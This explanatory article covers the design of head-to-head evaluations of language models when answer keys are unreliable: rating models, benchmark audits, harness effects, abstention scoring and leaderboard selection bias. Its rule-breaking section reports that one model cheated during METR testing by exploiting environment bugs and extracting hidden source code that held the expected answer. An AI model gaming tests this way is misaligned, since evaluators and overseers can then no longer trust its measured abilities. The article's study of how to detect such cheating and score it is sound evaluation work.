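# Designing head-to-head evaluations of language models when the correct answer is hard to establish

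## What a head-to-head comparison measures when no answer key can be trusted

A head-to-head evaluation gives two language models the same problem, or has each set problems for the other, and records which did better. The alternative is an exam, which scores each model separately and needs an answer key, a list of reference answers (also called ground truth) for marking the responses. A comparison seems to need less, since the organiser only has to tell which of two responses is better.

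Suppose an organiser asks two models how many solutions a certain equation has, and model A answers 1,152 while model B answers 1,296. She cannot solve the equation herself and knows nobody who has. At most one of the models is right, and quite possibly neither is. To justify naming a winner, she could ask a third model which answer looks better, let each model check the other's working for mistakes, or look for a computer program that can test the two numbers. Each method can produce a winner, but "winner" means something different in each case.

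The two models being compared are the contestants. A problem's author is the person or contestant who sets it, and a solver is a contestant who attempts it. A judge, human or model, says which of two answers is better. A checker, which can be a program, a person or a model, decides whether a single answer, or a single claim about an answer, is correct. A checker can reject both 1,152 and 1,296, but a judge who has to pick one will do so even if both are wrong.

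### From wins to ratings

A single result is weak evidence, so organisers usually collect many and turn them into ratings. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each contestant one number, a strength, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

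P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same strengths in smaller units, about 174 points to one unit of Bradley-Terry strength. When A is d points ahead,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, is the same formula with a problem in place of the second contestant. A solver has an ability a, a problem has a difficulty q, and

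P(A solves the problem) = 1 / (1 + e^(q − a))

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, rank language models with a formula of this kind.

Suppose A has ability 1.5 and B has ability 0.925, a gap of 100 Elo points, and both attempt the same 100 problems of difficulty 1. A solves each problem with probability 62% and B with probability 48%. If their successes are independent, A alone is right on about 32 problems and B alone on about 18. These 50 problems with exactly one correct answer give decisive pairs, and A wins 64% of them, as a 100-point lead predicts. If the difficulty rises to 3, the success rates drop to 18% and 11% and only about 25 pairs in 100 are decisive, but A still wins 64% of those. Under the model's assumptions, then, a comparison can recover the gap between two solvers even if nobody knows how hard the problems are.

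In the example, somebody knows which answers were correct, but the formulas work on any record of wins, however the organiser obtained it.

### Why answer keys fail on hard problems

One response is to pay experts for a better key. Three sets of auditors checked in 2026 how well that had worked.

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. At release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of a fatal ambiguity in the statement or a mistake in the answer key or marking script. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. By 11 May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about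 a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these were 42% of the original 350 problems. The share was no higher in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) than in the rest (128 of 300). The changelog doesn't break the problems down by type of fault, so the 42% shouldn't be read as the share of wrong answers in the key.

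In programming, hidden tests serve as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, each vetted by three experts before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers re-examined each task, and they found material faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out, and 5.1% had other faults. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362.

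OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then retracted the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share as "~30%", but both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any faults the filter missed would raise it. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model can therefore win with a wrong answer, or miss a win with a right one if the tests are too strict.

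These projects did not lack expertise, and selection probably explains part of their high error rates. Builders of hard benchmarks want problems that current models fail, and a model can fail a problem either because it is hard or because the key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, an image-recognition test whose labels other researchers had since checked by hand. Of all the labels, 11.1% were wrong. All 66 classifiers in a group got the same 1,892 images "wrong", and 61% of the 1,833 with a settled label were mislabelled.

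The share of bad labels after such a screen equals the share before it, times the fraction of bad labels that get through, divided by the fraction of all images that get through. Guo's counts imply that about 21% of the mislabelled images got through, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones, so the share of bad labels rose from 11.1% to about 61% (0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038). Guo tested image classifiers, so the 61% need not carry over to language models, but the formula applies to any kind of model. It also explains why OpenAI found so many faults in the tasks o3 kept failing.

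The statistics that rank solvers can also help find faulty benchmark items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, to flag suspect items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

A faulty answer key does not always change how models rank. If every model fails a broken problem, the problem lowers all their scores without changing their order. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model used as an auditor flagged 125 medical questions whose keys looked wrong, outdated or open to dispute. Removing them raised the scores of all twelve tested models by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between two of them. Correcting FrontierMath also seems to have raised scores and left the ranking broadly similar, though this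 comes from a second-hand summary, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 152 apparent failures on three public benchmarks and attributed 148 of them to the benchmark or its grader. On one of the three, PHYBench, the grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three models on PHYBench, with 26.5% against 46.5% for the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Afterwards it came first, with 90.2% against 89.9%. The corrected ranking may favor GPT-5.6-Sol, because the physicists audited only questions that it had failed. They removed flawed questions that had hurt it but not any that had helped it. Even so, faulty grading had put GPT-5.6-Sol 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when the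 two may have been about equal.

A model can also gain an advantage on a broken problem by remembering its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the release notes that mention the parameter. A head-to-head comparison on such tasks would partly measure which model was trained on more text about the software.

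### Four conditions that end ordinary benchmarking

In all these cases people could still find the mistakes and often repair them. Marro and colleagues consider what happens when people can't. They describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary benchmarks no longer measure any significant improvement among the strongest models and at least one of four conditions holds.

1. People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier.
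2. People cannot verify a proposed reference answer.
3. People cannot assess a whole solution.
4. People cannot tell a hard question from an ill-posed one.

They argue for the first condition on the grounds that a useful question must be too hard for current models, have a definite answer and still be one that someone is able to write. Making a question longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than it adds difficulty.

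Better tools could help with the second and third conditions, but Marro and colleagues argue that somebody still has to use them correctly and interpret the results. Formal proof, in which a program such as Lean checks every step, gives a much stronger guarantee, but only that the proof fits the formal statement of the problem. A person has to confirm that this statement matches the intended question, and translating an informal proof can take more work than writing it did. Without formalisation, people have to check the proof by reading it, which Epoch AI describes as extremely labour-intensive in its introduction to a collection of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

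As for the fourth condition, everyone may fail to solve a problem because it needs a new idea, its statement omits something, it assumes knowledge the reader lacks, or it has no solution. Finding out which reason applies usually requires solving the problem or coming close.

Of these conditions, the audits best support the claim that the fourth already holds. Epoch's first estimate of its own error rate was a sixth of what the later review found, and most of the "hard" tasks in OpenAI's sample were faulty. The audits give less support to the claim that nobody can verify answers. The physicists working with Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions for CritPt, a set of advanced physics challenges. They derived reference solutions themselves and kept 54 of the 56 challenges they took on, some after repairs. For problems at that level, the obstacle still seems to be the cost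 of expert time, and an organiser who can afford it may do better to build a sound answer key than to go without.

### Three things a win can mean

Go back to 1,152 and 1,296. If A wins, the organiser could be claiming any of three things.

Someone who says model A won may mean that A's answer is correct, as established by a proof, a trusted key or a program that counts the solutions. The "ability" in the Rasch model is an ability to solve problems only if winning is defined this way. Under this definition, it is possible that neither model wins.

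She may mean that A's answer survived scrutiny. A critic, perhaps B, searched A's working for errors and found none that a checker would uphold, while someone did find such an error in B's. Marro and colleagues define correctness this way in their protocol. If the checker upholds only valid objections, a confirmed error counts against an answer, but a failed search shows only that these critics found nothing in the time they had. A stronger critic might later overturn the result. Depending on the rules, B could also have the right number and still lose because of a bad step in the derivation.

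Or she may mean only that a judge preferred A's answer. Preference is the easiest of the three to obtain, and it produces a winner even when both numbers are wrong. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) shows how far judges' verdicts can depart from the truth, using 4,530 answers about solar-cell research. The researchers could compute the correct values from 45,441 experimental records, so they withheld those values from the judges and checked the verdicts against them. Without the reference values, the strongest judge's agreement with the truth fell to 0.557, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Supplying passages of evidence raised it only to 0.576. That judge accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, and two smaller judges accepted 53.9% and 72.3%. The smaller judges also gave the top ranks to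 models that answered from memory and invented things. Accepting or rejecting an answer is a different task from choosing between two, but a judge that mistakes an invented figure for a real one is likely to have trouble with both.

Readers cannot tell from a rating which of these claims it supports. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning whether the wins came from proofs, failed objections or a judge's taste.

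### Four choices for the designer

An organiser without a trusted answer key has to decide who writes the problems. People are slow and may no longer be able to write problems that are hard enough. The competing models can write them quickly, but if a model earns points whenever its rival fails, it also earns points for writing impossible problems.

The organiser must therefore decide who, if anyone, has to be able to solve a problem before it counts. Requiring that someone can solve it keeps out impossible problems. It can also keep out sound problems that are too hard for the chosen solver, and those may be the ones the organiser most wants to use.

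She then has to choose whether an answer checker, a search for errors, or a judge's preference decides a win. That choice determines which of the three claims her ranking can support.

An evaluator can drop the cases that nobody can settle or record them as draws, and the choice can substantially change the measured gap between two models. Suppose she can settle only 50 of 100 problems, and model A wins 32 of them while model B wins 18. If she drops the rest, A has won 64% of the contests and leads by 100 Elo points. If she counts the rest as draws, worth half a win to each model, A's share falls to 57% and its lead to 49 points.

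## Setting the rules of the match

Once the organiser has decided who writes the problems and what counts as a win, she should fix the remaining conditions of the match before running either model. Any of the rules below can change which model wins, so if she sets them after seeing results, she may pick the winner without meaning to.

### Tools and scaffolding

A harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around a model. It sends the model the problem, gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work it sees at the next step.

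ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of each run (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

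| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

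The best scores under the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both use the "max" setting. The effort setting mattered a great deal under the standard harness and hardly at all under the other.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all providers alike and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues the opposite, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and sells its models with that reasoning retained. When it turned on retention and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,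 with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was arguing for settings that raise its own scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support its claim about how much those settings matter.

A harness matters to a head-to-head comparison if it helps one model more than the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. Under the standard harness, Astra leads Opus 5 by about 32 points. If each model gets a harness built to suit it, the lead may nearly disappear because both score near the maximum.

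The worst choice is to test one model on a common harness and the other on its maker's own. A widely repeated comparison did this, setting Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose figure came from the standard harness. The Next Web made the same mistake in its launch coverage but later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. An organiser who has the resources should run every pair twice, once on a common harness and once with each maker's own, and label the results separately, as ARC Prize now does. If the winner changes, the result depends on the harness.

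Tools raise the same problem. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, in a third harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote board parsers, search algorithms and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In the equation example, a model that can run code might count the solutions by brute force, and the contest would then test programming as much as mathematics. That's fine if the organiser wants to know which model gets the right number by any means. Web search is riskier, since a model may find a published answer or expose a secret problem. ARC Prize keeps search off to protect its secret problems, and its testing policy requires any other tool to be listed in a public configuration file.

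### Attempts, time and money

Suppose model A always solves the same 50 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while model B has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, A wins by 50 to about 30. With five attempts per problem, and credit if any of them is right, B wins by about 83 to 50 (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

Crediting the best of several attempts makes sense when the right one is easy to recognise, as with a program that has good tests. Without an answer key, it is usually hard to recognise, so a better rule is to let each contestant try as often as its budget allows but submit only one answer, which makes choosing the right attempt part of the task.

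Luck can still affect the result of a single submission. The organiser can reduce its effect by repeating the whole match and averaging the results, which costs more but doesn't reward a lucky best try. ARC Prize scores only one run, so chance could easily explain why Astra scored 1.3 points higher at "high" effort than at "max" with the Provider Adapter.

The choice of budget unit favours some models over others. Equal spending helps the model with the lower price, while an equal number of tokens helps the one that uses fewer tokens to reason. A higher effort setting does not always cost more. Under the standard harness, Astra's best run was also its cheapest, and a $30,000 cap would have stopped all the others. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter ran about 3.7 times as fast as the standard harness, so a tight time limit would have widened the gap between them.

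The rules must cover what happens when a contestant reaches a limit. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, yet all twelve runs in the table cost more, and neither the policy nor the results page explains the exception. The organiser could count a stopped run as a loss or score whatever the model had finished. Server failures need a separate rule. Counting them as losses lowers a model's score because of its maker's infrastructure, but unlimited reruns can give the model extra attempts. When ARC Prize can't complete a reasoning level reliably, it leaves that level out and promises to explain why.

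### What each side sees of earlier rounds

OpenAI's experiment concerned memory within one game, but the organiser also has to decide what carries over from one problem to the next. If both models start each problem afresh, the order of the problems doesn't matter and the results are closer to independent, which is an assumption behind the standard error bars on a rating. Letting the models keep their notes tests whether they learn during the match, which may be the ability she cares about. But an early misunderstanding can then make a model lose several rounds, and linked rounds provide less information than the same number of separate ones.

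A model that sees its rival's earlier answers can copy a method that worked, which narrows the measured gap. If the models write problems for each other, it can also target a weakness it has seen. A model that sees the running score may gamble when it is behind. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this because the models don't know how ARC Prize will score them and can't see their scores as they play.

### Rule-breaking

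METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

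| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

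How the organiser counts cheating can decide a match. For example, model A might solve 50 of 100 problems honestly, cheat on 20 and fail 30, while model B solves 60 honestly and fails 40. If cheating counts as failure, B wins 60 to 50, and if it counts as success, A wins 70 to 60. If the organiser drops the 20 problems on which A cheated, and B solved 12 of them, A wins 50 to 48.

Treating cheating as a loss seems the best default, because a model can gain from cheating under either alternative. But this rule can understate A's ability, since A might have solved some of those 20 problems honestly if the exploit had not been there. Publishing all three results, as METR did, lets readers see how much the outcome depends on the choice of rule. The instructions should also state what the rules forbid, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.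 A penalty only applies to cheating that someone detects, and many organisers won't be able to read a model's raw reasoning, as METR could with Sol.

### When a model may decline to answer

If a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong one loses c points. A model whose answer is right with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) on average by giving it, so answering pays only if

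p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With c = 0.25, the threshold falls to 20%. A blind guess on a question with five options has a 20% chance of being right, so it earns nothing on average.

Suppose model A answers all 100 problems and gets 60 right, while model B declines 40, gets 50 right and gets 10 wrong. If wrong answers carry no penalty, A wins by 60 to 50. If each wrong answer loses c points, A still wins with c = 0.25, by 50 to 47.5, but B wins with c = 1, by 40 to 20. A small penalty suits uses in which people can easily spot and discard a wrong answer. If someone will act on the answer without checking it, c should be larger.

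These thresholds apply only if the organiser adds up points over the whole match. If she declares a winner on each problem instead, the size of c no longer matters, because with any penalty a right answer beats no answer and no answer beats a wrong one. Suppose a draw counts as half a win and the rival answers and is right with probability r. The model should then answer whenever p > 1 − r. (Its expected wins minus losses are p − r if it answers and 1 − 2r if it declines.) A rule meant to reward honest doubt would therefore reward knowledge of the opponent. For example, a model that is 25% sure should answer against a rival that is right 80% of the time, but a model that is 65% sure should decline against one that is right 30% of the time.

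Papers differ on whether to tell contestants the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating a confidence target in the instructions, since students would reasonably object to an unspecified penalty for errors in an exam. (It pairs a 75% target with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tested products that answer questions from a collection of documents, applied a penalty of 4 without telling the providers. It aimed to measure how readily each product, as sold, declines to answer, and stating the penalty might have changed that.

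Stating the rule may not make a model follow it. Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a 75% target, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier tests by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, though at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

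An organiser could instead have the models answer everything, collect an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and apply the threshold herself. Moon also tried this, after adjusting the models' estimates on questions with known answers. It beat the "I abstain" line at a 50% target when the adjustment was learned on the same questions, but did worse than the line at 75% when the adjustment was learned on a different question set. This result is discouraging for anyone without an answer key, who would have to use an adjustment learned on easier problems.

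### Who may enter, and which results count

Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest rating. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a chance error that averages zero. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors, however, averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the published rating is too high by about that much on average. Against evenly matched opponents, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n Elo points. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the published rating is about 17 points too high on average.

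Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. To test the effect, they entered two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine in between.

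"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, also reported unequal access to the site's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. The researchers also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mixture and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

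The operators, who now call the site Arena, disputed much of it. They replied that any provider could test multiple variants, under a policy public since March 2024. They also said that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as judge, so the training result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The identical copies had overlapping error margins. The claim that private testing could add 100 points rested on a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in.

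Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Its figure of 11 points is close to what the formula above gives (about 14), and ten variants would have to differ in real quality to produce a gain of 100 points. In that case the company has mostly found a better model, so the rating is largely deserved, even though having more tries is an unfair advantage over rivals. But the complaint about selection still holds when error margins overlap, because two identical copies will usually get different ratings, and a company that can hide the lower one benefits from the difference.

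The model on the leaderboard may also differ from the one people can use. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 8 September, labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. It also provides for a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, a provider that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, and nobody can halt a test of a public model once it has begun. But a later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven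 AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published and a strict limit on the number of variants tested at a time, for example three.

If a rating is 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, pooling those votes with 2,000 new ones reduces the excess to about 6 points. Using only the new votes would remove it entirely.

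Hidden variants matter less when they resemble each other. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that on a fixed set of questions, 27 related variants might call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to support a claim of superiority, even with no hidden variants.

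The same bias arises when models are entered openly, because the top-scoring model has probably been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the two models tied for first among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified scored 0.9 points too high. That is more than the median improvement of 0.8 points among new records on the benchmark in 2025.

For a match between two models, the simplest protection is for each company to name one fixed version in advance and to publish the result whatever it is. A company that wants to try several variants first can do so on separate problems.

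### What the rule sheet must state

Rules sometimes have to change after a contest begins. An entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from October 2026 records a new way of scoring how reliably models use the command line, which moved many of them, and promises recalculated scores for older results. Without a dated record like this, readers could take a change in the rules for a change in the models. A published rule sheet should therefore give:

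- the exact version of each model, its reasoning setting and its instructions
- the harness, the tools, and whether both sides had the same ones
- the number of attempts, who chooses the final answer, and how many times the match was repeated
- the limits on time, tokens and money, and what happens when a model reaches one or a server fails
- what each side sees of earlier rounds, its rival's answers and the score
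- what counts as cheating, how the organiser looks for it and how she scores it
- the reward for declining, the penalty for a wrong answer, whether points add up across problems, and whether the contestants know all this
- who must be able to solve a problem before it counts, and how draws and dropped results enter the ranking
- how many variants each company tested, when it chose its entry, and which results remain unpublished
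- the date of the rules and of every later change, with the results it affected

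## Deciding whether at least one contestant must be able to solve the problem

An organiser who requires that somebody can solve each problem must define "can solve", because a problem can meet one definition and fail another. The phrase could mean that a person or model already has a verified solution, is able to find one from the problem statement alone, or found one during the match.

### Three meanings of "able to solve"

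The hash function SHA-256 scrambles any text into a number 256 binary digits long. Suppose an author picks a random string of 64 characters, computes its hash and asks for a text with that hash. The author has a solution that anyone can verify by hashing the string. But nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash, so even the author couldn't solve the puzzle without the string. A solver would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ texts, or 10⁷⁷, which would take 10⁶⁵ seconds at a trillion texts a second. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

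Having a solution therefore doesn't show that anyone can find it. The difference between having a solution and being able to find one is usually smaller than in the hash example. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), models wrote puzzles with working solutions, then each model tried to solve its own puzzles without its notes. The models solved 90.0% of them.

A model that fails a problem in the match may still be able to solve it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol three times on each of 25 hard mechanics problems. It solved 24 at least once but only 16 all three times.

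A correct answer can also mislead, especially on multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of its questions. If every question had four options and all 15 models guessed independently at random, the expected figure would be 98.7%.

### How double failures can reverse the result

Suppose model A solves 10% of a set of hard problems and model B solves 5%. Suppose also that their successes are independent, so that knowing whether A solved a problem tells you nothing about B. On 1,000 problems, the expected results are:

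| Who solves the problem | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both | 5 |
| Only A | 95 |
| Only B | 45 |
| Neither | 855 |

Only 14% of the problems give decisive pairs, and A wins 68% of those. Another 85.5% are double failures, in which both answers are wrong.

If the organiser keeps only the 145 problems that at least one model solved, A's accuracy rises to 69% and B's to 34%. A still solves twice as many problems as B, but the new accuracies aren't ordinary exam scores, because B must have solved every remaining problem that A failed. Under the Rasch model, the original accuracies of 10% and 5% correspond to a gap of 130 Elo points, while 69% and 34% would correspond to 250, an increase due entirely to the filter. The organiser can avoid this by counting wins in the decisive pairs, which still gives 130.

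Now suppose she has a judge pick a winner on all 1,000 problems. The judge always chooses the correct answer in a decisive pair but favours A in only 40% of the other 860, perhaps because B's answers look more polished. A then wins 95 + 344 = 439 contests, or 43.9%, and loses despite being the better model. The same would happen with any such judge who favoured A in fewer than about 47% of those 860. On the 145 problems that at least one model solved, the original judge would give A 67% of the wins.

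This is a strong reason to require solvability, but the organiser can't pick out those 145 problems without knowing which answers are correct. If she knew that, she could name the winners herself and wouldn't need the judge. She therefore needs other evidence that a problem is solvable, or a checker that can reject both answers.

### When the models fail together

Real models rarely succeed and fail independently. If A solves every problem that B solves, the 1,000 problems produce 50 decisive pairs, all won by A, and 900 double failures. If A and B never solve the same problem, there are 150 decisive pairs, 100 of them won by A, and 850 double failures.

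So at these low success rates, correlation barely affects the number of double failures. The judge in the example would still make B the winner, with A on 43% or 44%. But A's share of the decisive pairs can range from 67% to 100% with no change in either model's accuracy, so a rating based on decisive pairs alone can change a lot with the overlap between the models. The Rasch model accounts for overlap that arises because some problems are harder than others, but not for two models failing together because they learned the same mistake.

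Shared mistakes also make agreement a poor substitute for an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong option, and that more accurate models did so more often. In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models nearly always had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

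Choosing dissimilar models makes them somewhat less likely to share a wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They judged similarity by how much the patterns in one model's writing helped a compression program shorten another's. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so even carefully chosen models will sometimes agree on a mistake.

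### Four rules compared

The organiser can ask the author for a solution, let critics challenge the author's answer, require exactly one of two solvers to succeed, or ask only for a well-posed question.

| Rule | What it admits | What it excludes | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author must show a solution | Problems that are easy to build backwards, even if nobody can solve them forwards | Problems the author can't solve, including open ones | Constructions that are hard to reverse |
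| The author's answer must survive challenge | Problems that no program can check, including some with wrong answers | Problems on which critics find a mistake in the author's answer | Careful answers, but also mistakes that are hard to spot |
| Exactly one of two solvers must succeed | Problems that separate the two solvers, sometimes by luck | Problems that both solve or both fail | Finding a weakness in one particular solver |
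| The question must be well posed | Anything with a definite answer, including open problems | Ambiguous or contradictory questions, if someone notices | Problems that nobody can solve, if authors gain from failures |

Asking for a solution works best when a program can check it. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write integration problems. The model supplies a function and its integral, and a program differentiates the integral to confirm that the two match. For example, the model could multiply −1/x by sin(ln|x|) and differentiate the product to get (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x². Differentiating is routine, but the solver has to integrate the result, which is usually harder.

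The hash puzzle uses the same trick, but produces a problem nobody can solve. It still passes the check, so a contest that rewards authors for defeating solvers would reward it. The strongest authors in The Token Games, which requires a working solution, did favour hashing and cryptography. An organiser could exclude hash puzzles by making each author solve its own problem again without notes. But this would also have removed 10% of Henniger and Poesia's valid puzzles, and opponents had solved about half of that 10%.

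If no program can check the solution, the author's answer is only a claim. In *MathDuels* (2026), for example, each author writes a problem and its reference answer together, so someone else has to check that answer for mistakes.

Marro and colleagues let critics challenge the author's answers so that problems with wrong reference answers can be removed. Suppose an author answers 80 of its own 100 problems correctly, and critics find 14 of the 20 mistakes without rejecting any correct answers. The contest keeps 86 problems, of which 6 (7%) have wrong reference answers. If the critics share the author's misconceptions, they will find fewer mistakes, and a larger percentage of the remaining problems will have wrong reference answers.

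Asking only for a well-posed question brings back the danger that contestants will write impossible problems to defeat their rivals. Lai and colleagues guard against it by giving the author no reward unless a checker accepts the problem and its answer:

reward = (1 if the checker accepts, otherwise 0) × (1 − solver's success rate)

As evidence that this helps, they trained a small model on integrals written under this reward, and its score on a set of competition problems rose from 28.8% to 51.0% after three rounds. With R-Zero, an earlier method that takes the solver's most common answer as correct, it reached 30.5%. The comparison measures how useful the problems were for training, which is only indirect evidence of how fair they would be in a contest.

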